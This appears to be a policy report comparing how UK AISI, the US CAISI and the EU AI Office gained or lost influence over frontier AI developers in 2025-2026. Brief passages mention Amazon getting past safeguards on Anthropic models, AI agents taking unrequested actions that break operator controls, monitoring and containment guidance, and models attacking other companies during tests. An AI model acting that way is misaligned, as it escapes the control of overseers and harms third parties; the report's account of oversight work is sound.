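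The institute probably changed what Burnham said and proposed, while the attack probably made him act that week. The government's agenda changed, but none of the measures required an AI company to do anything. Amodei announced the same day that Anthropic would delay the next stage of its latest model by six weeks to improve its safety, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. No published account connects that decision with the institute.

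### Influence without legal powers

In September 2026 Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to the institute for testing before release, although it had provided the first Mythos five months earlier. Mondaq calls this a first for a major model. The government's responses gave Anthropic little reason to change its mind. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* reports that when the Liberal Democrat leader, Sir Ed Davey, raised the matter in the Commons, Prime Minister Burnham replied that AI posed risks to national security but could also help to reduce them. The Cabinet Office pointed out that the institute had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

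In November, Burnham still relied on persuasion. He asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluations, but they could legally refuse both.

Ministers have discussed stronger arrangements for two years but have not introduced any. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the institute would receive binding regulatory functions, and the government stressed its scientific research in reply, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). Two months later LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) criticised the government for still not introducing the bill promised in Labour's manifesto, and proposed the institute as the "regulator of choice". In August 2026 Narayan said he would consider regulation to force testing before release if the government needed it, according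 to ITPro's *Reports*. By mid-September ministers had not published a consultation on an AI bill.

Establishing the institute in law would stop a prime minister who lost interest from quietly closing it, but would not necessarily let it demand a model from a company. The institute would need a separate power to do that, with a penalty for companies that refuse.

For now the institute is part of a government department, and what it can say publicly depends partly on ministers. Its staff work under strict non-disclosure agreements, although Mint's columnist writes that many of them privately want more government intervention in AI. The directors' warning became public because Burnham asked them to publish it. A prime minister who found a similar letter inconvenient could leave it unpublished, and the public might never know it existed.

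Burnham's interest may not last either. The Week notes that, judging by his first four months in office, his plans could change considerably before the 2027 summit. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that a global agreement needs the United States and China, but President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails. If the compact fails, Burnham may decide that AI safety offers him little political reward.

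Regulation could also take work away from the institute. The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants an independent body to oversee AI, alongside a stronger UK AISI with a basis in law. If the new body hired its own testers, companies might give it their models and neglect the institute, because only the new body could punish them. OpenAI has instead suggested giving the institute a central role in any new system.

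Making the institute the regulator would avoid that rivalry but change its relationship with the companies. The institute has always refused to issue what it calls "government safety certificates" and says it never endorses a model as safe. A regulator that decides whether a model can go on sale would have to do something very similar, and defend the decision if a company challenged it in court. Company engineers who now show the institute their problems to get help might consult lawyers first.

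This difficulty would be smaller if UK AISI ran the tests and a separate regulator enforced the rules. Parliament would then have to require companies to submit their models to the institute and require the regulator to respond to the institute's findings. Otherwise the new regulator could take over the important decisions, even if the institute kept its researchers and reputation.

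## Why did the American institute lose influence in Washington?

In 2026, CAISI lost two directors within three months, officials stopped it from publishing its assessments, and the White House gave other agencies the lead on the tests it cared about most. This happened even though CAISI tests many of the same models as UK AISI and its staff have a reputation as some of the best technical experts in Washington, according to Transformer. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment work on OpenAI's models.

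### The same tests for a new purpose

The Biden administration set up the institute at NIST in late 2023, soon after the president signed an executive order on safe AI. President Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, but he left the institute in place. A month later, reports of layoffs at NIST put its future in doubt. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, quoted by Fortune (2025), warned that the savings from layoffs would be "trivial" and the harm to national security immense.

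In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI and gave it a purpose that Republicans could support. He told it to evaluate national security risks, compare American models with foreign ones, search models for hidden backdoors and resist unnecessary foreign regulation. The full list is in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a proposal from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. Staff could continue testing whether models can help someone build a biological weapon, because this work suited both the old purpose and the new one.

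The administration's AI Action Plan added 15 more tasks the following month, from organising a hackathon to helping collect intelligence on foreign AI projects. CAISI had only 20 to 30 full-time employees, by the America First Policy Institute's count, or at most two for each task in the plan. The Institute for Progress, another think tank, points out that the plan only recommended these tasks. CAISI therefore had a broad formal remit, but other agencies did not have to follow its lead.

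### A director for four days

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run CAISI, but he lasted only four days. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that the White House removed him after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) includes a different account from department officials, who said that Burns was still completing his entry paperwork and training when they decided to choose someone else.

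The department did not explain why it changed its mind, so the Post's account could still be true. The White House had an obvious reason to object to Burns, who had worked at Anthropic. Earlier in the year the administration had declared the company a supply chain risk because it would not let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose". If officials learned where Burns had worked only after he started, the department had probably not secured the White House's support for him.

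The removal also made it harder for CAISI to recruit. Only a few companies build frontier models, so most people with direct experience of them have worked for one of those companies. Anyone CAISI hired from this group could now lose the job because the president's staff were quarrelling with their former employer.

Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science during Trump's first term. He knew how the government worked and had no link to Anthropic. But he took over just as other officials were becoming interested in the subject CAISI worked on.

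### The order of 2 June

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April made AI hacking an urgent problem for senior officials. According to the Institute for Progress, the White House hurriedly set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called in the heads of banks. Weeks later, CISA, the agency that helps defend civilian government networks and critical infrastructure, still had no access to the model.

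At first CAISI seemed to benefit. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) presented CAISI's May agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as a sharp change in the White House's approach. But later that month, the Commerce Department removed the details from its website without explanation.

Trump then signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), divides the work on frontier models in this way:

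- The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA develop classified tests of models' cyber capabilities and design the voluntary scheme for early government access.
- The NSA's director decides which models are powerful enough for the scheme, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA and defence officials.
- The Treasury leads a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and coordinates repairs, with help from the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director.
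- The Commerce Department, through NIST's director, gives advice on the tests and the access scheme.

The order does not mention CAISI. It also leaves Commerce off the list of those the NSA's director must consult before deciding whether the scheme covers a model. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, reports that a May draft left the department out of all the consultations. Someone evidently argued for Commerce before Trump signed the order, but won it only an advisory role.

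The NSA was a reasonable choice for classified work on hacking because it has deep expertise in the subject and can compare a model's abilities with secret intelligence. CAISI leads on unclassified tests, so its work became less important once the White House decided that the most important tests would be classified, even though it kept all its existing duties.

Three days later, in a national security memorandum, Trump told the NSA's AI Security Center and others to work with industry on protecting advanced AI. That work could include joint testing, according to *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress. The NSA could now build the kind of relationship with developers that had made CAISI useful.

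CAISI lost the work to other agencies, some of which were no better equipped to do it. The order provided no new money, and the Treasury had made no specific request to fund the clearinghouse in the 2027 fiscal year. The administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and wanted to cut its budget by another $700m, according to the Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University.

### The halt to publication

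On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they put the order into effect. According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, one of those officials was Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. CAISI could still test models and share its results inside the government. Some officials complained that the order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

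There is a security case for a pause, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into networks could help an attacker. But two months earlier, according to the House Science Committee's hearing briefing *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), the administration had asked Congress for $5m for CAISI's "research and publishing of evaluations of frontier models". Either the White House had changed its view of publication after Mythos, or the people who wrote the budget and those who implemented the order wanted different things.

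The halt in publication reduced CAISI's publicity and left its reputation dependent on a few officials, who were free to ignore its results. Companies, researchers and members of Congress could no longer read its new assessments for themselves. In Carpenter's account, officials at successful American agencies won support from varied groups who could see that their work was useful.

In a letter of 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican who read CAISI's reports, asked Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to let CAISI continue its work and publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that the reports helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models and gave other researchers something to build on. He accepted that the NSA had essential expertise and wanted it to work with CAISI.

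Budd's letter is good evidence that CAISI had Republican support, but there is little sign that the letter changed the decision. In August members of Congress were still asking why the reports had stopped. The one partial exception is the assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 that NIST listed in November. If officials did allow reports on foreign models, they had kept the reports Budd praised most while stopping those that might embarrass an American company.

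### Anthropic's models go offline

While CAISI was losing its public voice, Amazon found a way past the safeguards on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. On 12 June, at Trump's direction, Lutnick called Dario Amodei to say export controls were coming. The controls were so broad that Anthropic had to take both models offline, and Lutnick told Amodei that this was the aim, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

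CAISI appears to have tested the model only days earlier, but the people who shaped the government's response were mostly politicians and their aides. Transformer cites a Politico list of them that includes Bessent, Cairncross, Lutnick, three White House aides and Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. The list does not include CAISI's director, Fall, who held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday, after the models had gone offline.

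Cybersecurity experts later told the administration that other leading models had the same weakness. CAISI tests models from several developers, so it was well suited to check this. A comparison before 12 June might have shown whether Anthropic's models were unusually dangerous or whether the government was punishing one company for a weakness that others shared.

CAISI seems to have had more influence over how the dispute ended. A US official told Axios that Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to prove it had already fixed the problem. CAISI and the NSA said the changes were not good enough, so Anthropic made more. Agency heads gradually approved the results, and the models returned on 1 July. If this account is right, CAISI passes the test for influence, because Anthropic wanted to relaunch with weaker safeguards and had to strengthen them first.

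The evidence for that success is weak. It comes from one unnamed official, who had a reason to present a chaotic episode as a careful technical review, and it does not separate CAISI's influence from the NSA's. Anthropic, by contrast, said CAISI's researchers had tested both its old and new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong" (Mitchell, 2026, *SCOOP*). The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless CAISI thought the old safeguards were strong in general but still wanted a particular gap closed.

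CAISI also had a peripheral role in the next decision, when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. It seems to have helped decide what Anthropic had to repair but to have had little say in whether a model should be available at all.

### A centre without a permanent head

Fall resigned on 20 July, after about three months. Neither he nor the Commerce Department gave a public reason in the first reports, so it is unclear whether he left in protest. His resignation followed another snub earlier that month, when the White House announced the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, without listing CAISI among the agencies involved, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*.

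NIST's director, Arvind Raman, also became acting head of CAISI. He could speak for it with more authority than a junior official, but he also had to run NIST, whose budget the administration wanted to cut by more than half. In November CAISI still had no permanent director.

The change of name to CAISSI that autumn mattered much less than the one in 2025, because Trump's order on "super intelligence" applied to the whole executive branch and did not single out CAISI. The NSA's AI Security Center became the Super Intelligence Security Center, and NIST's consortium changed its name too. A NIST topic page first published in 2017 is now called *Super intelligence* and was last updated on 30 September.

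On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The other members named in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. None comes from Commerce or NIST. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and its report is due around 1 February 2027.

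Trump also assigned the Force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, according to wording quoted in Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. This overlaps with CAISI's role as industry's "primary point of contact". Companies may still call CAISI with technical questions, but the Force is now the better contact for those that want a political decision.

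In November, the Associated Press revealed that the White House had informally asked CAISI staff to report to one of its offices. This could help the centre by giving staff the access they had lacked in June, but it could also harm it. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that the public needed nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in such institutions. An informal reporting line protects those experts poorly, because nobody outside can tell when it begins, what staff must report or whether officials have asked for changes.

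### Who else wants the work?

CAISI now shares its subject with at least six other bodies, and most of them have something it lacks.

| Body | Main claim on frontier AI | Advantage over CAISI | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA and its Super Intelligence Security Center | Classified cyber tests; decides which models the June scheme covers | Secret intelligence and a role set out in a presidential order | Its tests focus on cyber capabilities |
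| CISA | Jointly develops the tests and the access scheme | Can issue binding security directives to civilian agencies | Lost a third of its staff |
| Treasury | Leads the clearinghouse | A secretary whom Trump and the banks trust | No specific money for the clearinghouse |
| Export-control bureau | Restricts access to models | Legal power that took two models offline | Not a specialist testing body |
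| National Cyber Director | Coordinates cyber policy from the White House | Helped to stop CAISI's publications | In conflict with the Treasury |
| Super Intelligence Force | Coordinates the government's work on AI | Reports directly to the president | New, and has yet to report |

These rivals also compete with one another. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved in AI, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had not acted urgently enough, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). CAISI could gain from such a quarrel if both sides wanted a neutral technical opinion. But in June they appear to have agreed that CAISI should have a smaller role.

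Cooperation had increased by the autumn. On 16 October CAISI, the NSA's centre and CISA issued joint guidance for companies whose AI agents take significant, unrequested actions that break the operator's controls. Its ten voluntary practices include watching agents at several levels of a system and proving that containment works before restarting them. ExecutiveGov reports that the practices draw on CAISI's experience running secure tests of frontier models.

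The agencies ask developers to voluntarily report incidents and near misses to both CAISI and the NSA's centre, according to the National Law Review. These reports could give CAISI real influence. If companies report honestly, CAISI will see patterns across developers that no single company can, and other officials may depend on its analysis. If companies send nothing, or report only to the NSA, the role will give CAISI little influence.

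The guidance is the best evidence that the NSA's arrival did not push CAISI out entirely. It also fits with the NSA judging cyber capabilities in secret while CAISI writes rules that ordinary companies can use. This work is useful, but it gives CAISI influence only over how developers prepare for accidents, not over which models the government tries to stop.

### Why the budget stayed at $10 million

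Congress gave CAISI $10m in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026. A two-year, $10m loan from the Technology Modernization Fund raised the total to about $15m a year in fiscal years 2025 and 2026. Fiscal year 2026 ended on 30 September, which may explain why the Associated Press used the lower figure of $10m in November.

The Institute for Progress puts the cost of a technical employee, including overheads, at about $350,000 a year. At that rate, $10m would pay for 28 people and leave nothing for computing. The think tank estimates that CAISI needs $26m a year for a basic version of its work and $84m to do all its tasks under the Action Plan. More money alone would not solve its recruitment problem, because most federal technical salaries are capped at $195,200, while the median software engineer at a leading AI company earns more than $500,000.

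The administration's 2027 budget request would more than double CAISI's funding, to $27m, while cutting the budget of its parent, NIST, from $1,847m to $854m. Much of the NIST cut comes from one-off projects that members of Congress had added and from a manufacturing programme that the White House wants to end. Still, given the increase it requested for CAISI, it seems unlikely that the administration simply wanted to starve the institute of money.

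Many members of Congress wanted to go further. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, said CAISI would need close to $100m a year. His bill to establish it in law, the AI Security and Innovation Act, authorises only $20m, the most that House rules allowed for a bill like his under a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. An authorisation only permits the spending, and Congress has to provide the money through a separate appropriation.

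Accounts differ on how the proposal for the larger sum failed. Transformer reports that the rule stopped amendments before anyone formally introduced them. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Obernolte offered a $100m amendment and withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need. Both accounts could be partly true, since members often discuss amendments they know they cannot pass. In either case, the rule protected the appropriators' control of spending and did not reflect a judgement on CAISI's work.

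### Law, distrust or location?

CAISI's weak legal basis made it easy to change. Without asking Congress, a commerce secretary gave it a new purpose, the White House removed its director, and officials stopped its reports. Companies and federal agencies also have no legal duty to follow its advice. But CAISI had no statute in 2024 either, so this weakness cannot explain why it lost influence in 2026. UK AISI has had much more influence without legal powers, and Trump could have given classified tests to the NSA even if a statute had guaranteed CAISI's existence.

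Partisan distrust is the obvious explanation for Burns's removal. Biden created the institute, its leader, Burns, came from a company that the White House disliked, and Trump has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax". But not all Republicans distrusted CAISI. Budd defended it, Obernolte tried to enlarge it, and Kratsios told a House hearing in July that it "can certainly benefit from more resources".

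The America First Policy Institute supports a budget of $50m to $100m for CAISI. It also wants Congress to set the centre's duties in law, partly because it fears that a future Democratic president could use the centre for diversity programmes, though it accepts that CAISI has not worked on any. Democrats fear that a hostile administration could close or control the centre. Both sides can therefore support setting its duties in law, so hostility between the parties is a poor explanation for the events of June.

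CAISI's position within the Commerce Department explains those events better. Its director answers to the head of NIST, who answers to the commerce secretary, while Bessent could speak directly to the president. In May, when officials were drafting the order, the Senate had only just confirmed Raman, and Fall had been in his job for a few weeks. Lutnick's standing had been weak, partly because colleagues thought he did not fully understand his department's jurisdiction. Export controls restored his standing in June, but another part of Commerce held that power.

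CAISI's place inside a department that promotes economic growth also explains only part of its loss of influence. UK AISI sits inside a similar department, but its chief technology officer also worked as an adviser to the Prime Minister. CAISI had nobody in a similar position. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, stepped down in March, and his colleague Sriram Krishnan was preparing to leave in June. The lack of a senior sponsor probably hurt CAISI most after Mythos made testing important enough for cabinet members to fight over.

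The administration proposed more money for CAISI in April, then gave others the lead on important tests in June. This also supports the prediction, drawn from Wilson, that an agency loses influence when it loses the lead on such tests, even if its budget is growing. The support is limited because Congress had not yet provided the money and the accounts of who influenced whom depend heavily on unnamed officials.

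### What Congress could change

The House Science Committee unanimously approved Obernolte's bill in June. The bill would write CAISI and its current duties into law and, if appropriators agreed, double its regular appropriation. Greater stability might attract researchers who don't want to leave a well-paid job for an office that could disappear. But the bill would not require any agency to wait for CAISI's results before acting on a model.

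Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have drafted a broader bill, the Great American AI Act. It would authorise $100m, move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in Commerce, and have it license the independent organisations that audit frontier models. Developers would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. Most Democrats objected to how widely the draft would override state AI laws, and Obernolte and Trahan had not introduced it by July. They have tried to pass parts of it separately.

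Some members of the Science Committee have discussed moving CAISI to another department. The Department of Energy has supercomputers and experience with national security research, the Department of War knows military uses, and the State Department could help with international agreements. Supporters of a move argue that Commerce's duty to promote business may conflict with an unwelcome test result. But a security department might classify most of CAISI's work and make companies and foreign partners more cautious about sharing information. Obernolte's bill orders a study instead of choosing a department.

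Moving CAISI out of NIST would also change which members of Congress oversee it. The Science Committee oversees the centre largely because it is responsible for NIST, so it could lose that role to the armed services or foreign affairs committee. After the November elections, House committee leaders defended their existing jurisdictions over AI, which makes a move harder.

Democrats will control the House from January 2027. Zoe Lofgren, their senior member on the Science Committee, said at the June session that she would have supported the $100m amendment. If Obernolte's bill doesn't pass before the new Congress begins, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. They would then have another chance to persuade the Appropriations Committee to raise the ceiling, and could do so without first settling where CAISI belongs.

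## Does a legal mandate give safety staff more influence?

Neither UK AISI nor CAISI can compel an AI company to do anything. The European Union's AI Office, by contrast, supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that refuse to cooperate. A law like this might also help safety staff inside companies, because they could tell their managers that their work is legally required.

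### A unit inside the Commission

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, not an independent agency. The *Commission Decision Establishing the European AI Office* placed it inside the department for communications networks, content and technology, and made it subject to that department's annual management plan. The department works under Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology. She and the other commissioners can overrule the Office, because fines and restrictions are formally the Commission's decisions.

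The Office does have a clear territory, which Wilson thought agency heads valued more than money. It has sole authority to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), so it does not have to compete with 27 national regulators. But its political head, like UK AISI's, has two aims. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* quotes Virkkunen as saying that the most important thing is to speed up work on Europe's own foundation models.

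*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) cites a Commission official who said the Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* counts 36 people in the unit that evaluates the most advanced models. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) reports a parliamentary reply in which Virkkunen gave a figure of over 40 and said most had technical backgrounds. By any of these counts, the team is less than half the size of UK AISI's technical staff.

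Hiring more people is difficult. The Commission pays by grade and normally employs only citizens of member states, which excludes most researchers at American and British companies. It has proposed 38 more posts for the Office, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Five members of the European Parliament from different political groups warned in May that the Office's resources did not match its tasks. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

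Outside experts fill part of the gap. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced a scientific panel of 60 people, who serve for two years and can alert the Office to dangers. They can advise on tests or help run them, but a part-time panel cannot follow a developer from week to week.

### One investigation, step by step

The main powers are in four articles of the AI Act. Article 91 covers demands for information, Article 92 evaluations of models, Article 93 fixes to models and restrictions on them, and Article 101 fines. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to companies with a turnover above €500m. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1 per cent for withholding information or access, but Article 101 sets the same maximum for those failures as for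 any other.

An invented case shows who has to agree to each step. An American developer with a turnover of €20bn sells a model in Europe. A software firm in Lyon builds an accounting product on it and finds that the model sometimes copies clients' passwords to an outside server. The developer blames the firm's settings, and the firm complains to the AI Office.

1. **Dialogue.** The Office decides whether to pursue the complaint and invites the developer to explain its tests and safeguards. It needs nobody's permission for this.
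2. **Information.** The developer's answers are vague, so the Commission sends a formal request with a deadline. The Office's staff write the questions, but they still depend on what the developer tells them.
3. **Evaluation.** The documents do not settle who is at fault. The Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, before it evaluates the model, but it does not need the Board's consent. It does need the Commission to order access.
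4. **Repair or restriction.** The testers confirm the leak. The developer offers to fix it, and the Commission can make that promise legally binding. If the offer is inadequate, the Commission can ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
5. **Fine.** The Commission opens proceedings, sends the developer its preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a reply. It can then impose a fine of up to €600m, which the EU's Court of Justice may cancel, reduce or increase.

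Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the access in the third step can include the model's weights, its source code and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what the testers did. Before it appoints outside experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers in the past 12 months.

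If the leak were urgent enough, the Commission could keep the model off the market before opening proceedings. The Commission would need evidence of a risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the act.

The Office can act in its own name only to start a dialogue or evaluate a model. Only the Commission can force a developer to do something. The Office's staff have some influence because commissioners would find it hard to withdraw a model without their technical findings, but commissioners don't have to act on those findings.

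The Commission is also under little pressure to act quickly. It has five years from an offence to impose a fine, and each investigative step restarts that period, up to a total of ten years in most cases. By then the developer might have replaced the model several times.

### Four months of enforcement

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says that the Office's "first tool of choice" is technical discussions with developers, and that it uses formal powers only when those discussions are not enough.

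The AI Office still sent its first formal requests within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler's date is probably more reliable, because Mätzler's firm represents model developers and saw the process from their side. Virkkunen told the news site Euractiv about the requests that week, according to its article *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

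By Virkkunen's count, about ten developers of the most advanced models had to answer questions about safety, and about 20 other companies had to explain how they handled copyright and training data. Mondaq puts the copyright group alone at more than 30, but that may be the total for both groups. *KI-Angriffe* (2026), a report by the German news agency dpa published in Rhein-Zeitung, names OpenAI, Anthropic and several unnamed Chinese companies among the recipients.

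The documents were titled "Simple request for information". A company may ignore a "simple" request when the Office is supervising AI products, but Article 91 requires developers of general-purpose models to reply, and the Commission can fine them if they don't. The Commission also sent guidance on how outside experts should evaluate a model. This guidance could be more useful to company safety teams than the questions, because they can show it to managers who want a cheaper test.

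In September the Commission said it was building secure facilities to test models itself (etailment, *EU-Kommission*, 2026). The following month Euronews reported that the Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their models' attacks on other companies. Lawyers disagreed about whether the AI Act covered those attacks (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). One difficulty is that the act governs models on the EU market, while the attacks happened during OpenAI's and Anthropic's own tests.

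On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents as the law required, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) also quotes her saying that companies did not always know what their agents were doing. When a company lacks this information, a duty to report cannot provide it to regulators.

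She said a formal investigation could still follow. By early December, no fine, compulsory evaluation or restriction of a model had become public. The Office had made companies answer its questions, but it is not known to have changed any decision about a model.

Four months is a short time for this kind of enforcement. Christoph compares it with enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. The Commission opened a case against X within months of the law applying to it, but none of the Commission's early cases led to a fine in the first year. He thinks opening cases was enough to make other platforms take the law more seriously. The AI Office could have a similar effect before it fines anyone, although outsiders would struggle to detect that effect.

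The AI Office and its outside evaluators had trouble getting access to Anthropic's Mythos, while UK AISI tested it almost immediately. Anthropic later offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. In this case, a trusted institute with no legal powers did better than a regulator whose legal powers had not yet taken effect. The next powerful model will be a fairer test of whether such powers help, because the Commission can now order access if the developer offers the model in the EU.

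### Pressure from companies and governments

The AI Act states developers' duties in broad terms, so its effect depends heavily on the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that explains how to meet them. Independent experts led the drafting from autumn 2024, with contributions from about 1,000 people and organisations. Developers had separate workshops with the experts, and campaign groups complained that this gave developers privileged access. The Commission published the final text in July 2025, more than two months late.

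Developers had a strong bargaining position because they could refuse to sign. Soares lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's AI company accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta rejected the code. The Commission responded by offering signatories more trust and warning other developers to expect more requests for information.

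In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models, partly to protect European developers. In 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked the EU to pause the act for two years. The lobbying partly succeeded. The EU then postponed many duties for high-risk AI products, which narrowed the Office's work, but it kept the start date for its powers over general-purpose models, the field that matters most to frontier developers.

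American pressure may be harder to resist. In July 2026 President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced an €890m fine on Google under a different law, and he warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". Fortune (2026) notes that the EU also sees its reliance on Amazon, Google and Microsoft as a weakness. The Commission's strongest power, banning a model, would also do Europe the most harm, because a ban on a leading model would immediately affect the European businesses that use it.

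By contrast, researchers and campaign groups urged the Commission in an open letter to use its powers with "confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. She wanted the Office to concentrate its small enforcement staff on the few developers with the most capable models.

### What a legal duty does for company staff

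American state laws put more weight on companies' own procedures. Besides its whistleblower rules, California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or tell an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Developers regularly send the state's emergency services office summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, information that outsiders would otherwise rarely see.

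New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties and allows 72 hours for incident reports. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the act. Illinois's SB 315 covers frameworks and incident reports but also includes audits, which SB 53 does not require.

Suppose a researcher needs two more weeks to finish testing whether a model can help someone make a virus. Without a law, she has to persuade the product manager that the result is worth a delay. If the law requires the company to follow its published framework, and the framework promises that test before every release, she can say that launching without it would be illegal. The company's lawyers then have a reason to support her, even if they know nothing about viruses. In Hickson's terms, the law has made her work more central.

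The European code could also help safety teams get resources. Its signatories promise to give the people responsible for the most serious risks suitable staff, money and computing power. OpenAI's Superalignment team had only a vague public pledge to cite when managers refused it compute. A team refused compute today could point out that the Commission may ask how the company is keeping its promise.

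These arguments depend on what a company's framework promises, and companies write their own frameworks. The researcher's case fails if her company's framework promises only "appropriate testing". A legal duty to follow a framework may even encourage lawyers to make it vaguer. Anthropic withdrew its general promise to pause in February 2026, a month after SB 53 came into force. No public evidence connects the two events, but the law did not prevent the change.

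The penalties also differ. SB 53 allows a fine of up to $1m for a violation. A company with annual revenue of $20bn earns that in less than half an hour. The European maximum for a company of that size would be about $600m. A manager who considers only the likely fine may therefore ignore the Californian duty, although publicity or an angry board could still change that decision.

### Edelman's study of symbolic compliance

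Laws of this kind can strengthen a department's formal position without changing what the company does. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied this problem in American civil-rights law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibited discrimination at work but did not specify in detail what employers had to do. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), she used a survey of 346 organisations to show that employers responded by creating anti-discrimination offices and rules. These offices and rules showed attention to the law but left managers much of their freedom.

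Edelman's later work examined how courts treated these structures. Personnel managers recommended internal grievance procedures as protection against lawsuits before judges had clearly accepted that idea. Judges gradually accepted it, and in 1998 the Supreme Court allowed employers to defend themselves against some harassment claims partly by showing that they had such a procedure. Edelman called this process "legal endogeneity", meaning that the organisations a law regulates help to determine what counts as obeying it.

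Edelman, Krieger and colleagues tested the theory in *When Organizations Rule* (2011) on 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Over time, judges became more likely to treat having a policy or procedure as evidence of fair treatment, without examining whether it worked. They did so most often when the employee had little power and when the case concerned something judges could not observe directly.

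The opinions do not prove that most of the procedures were useless, because few disputes reach a written judgment and some employers may have handled complaints well enough to avoid court. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006), which covered 708 private workplaces between 1971 and 2002, also found that some structures helped. Diversity among managers rose most broadly when employers made particular people responsible for progress, through plans, committees or specialist staff. Training managers about bias achieved much less. A legal duty may therefore work better when it gives a named person a task and the means to complete it.

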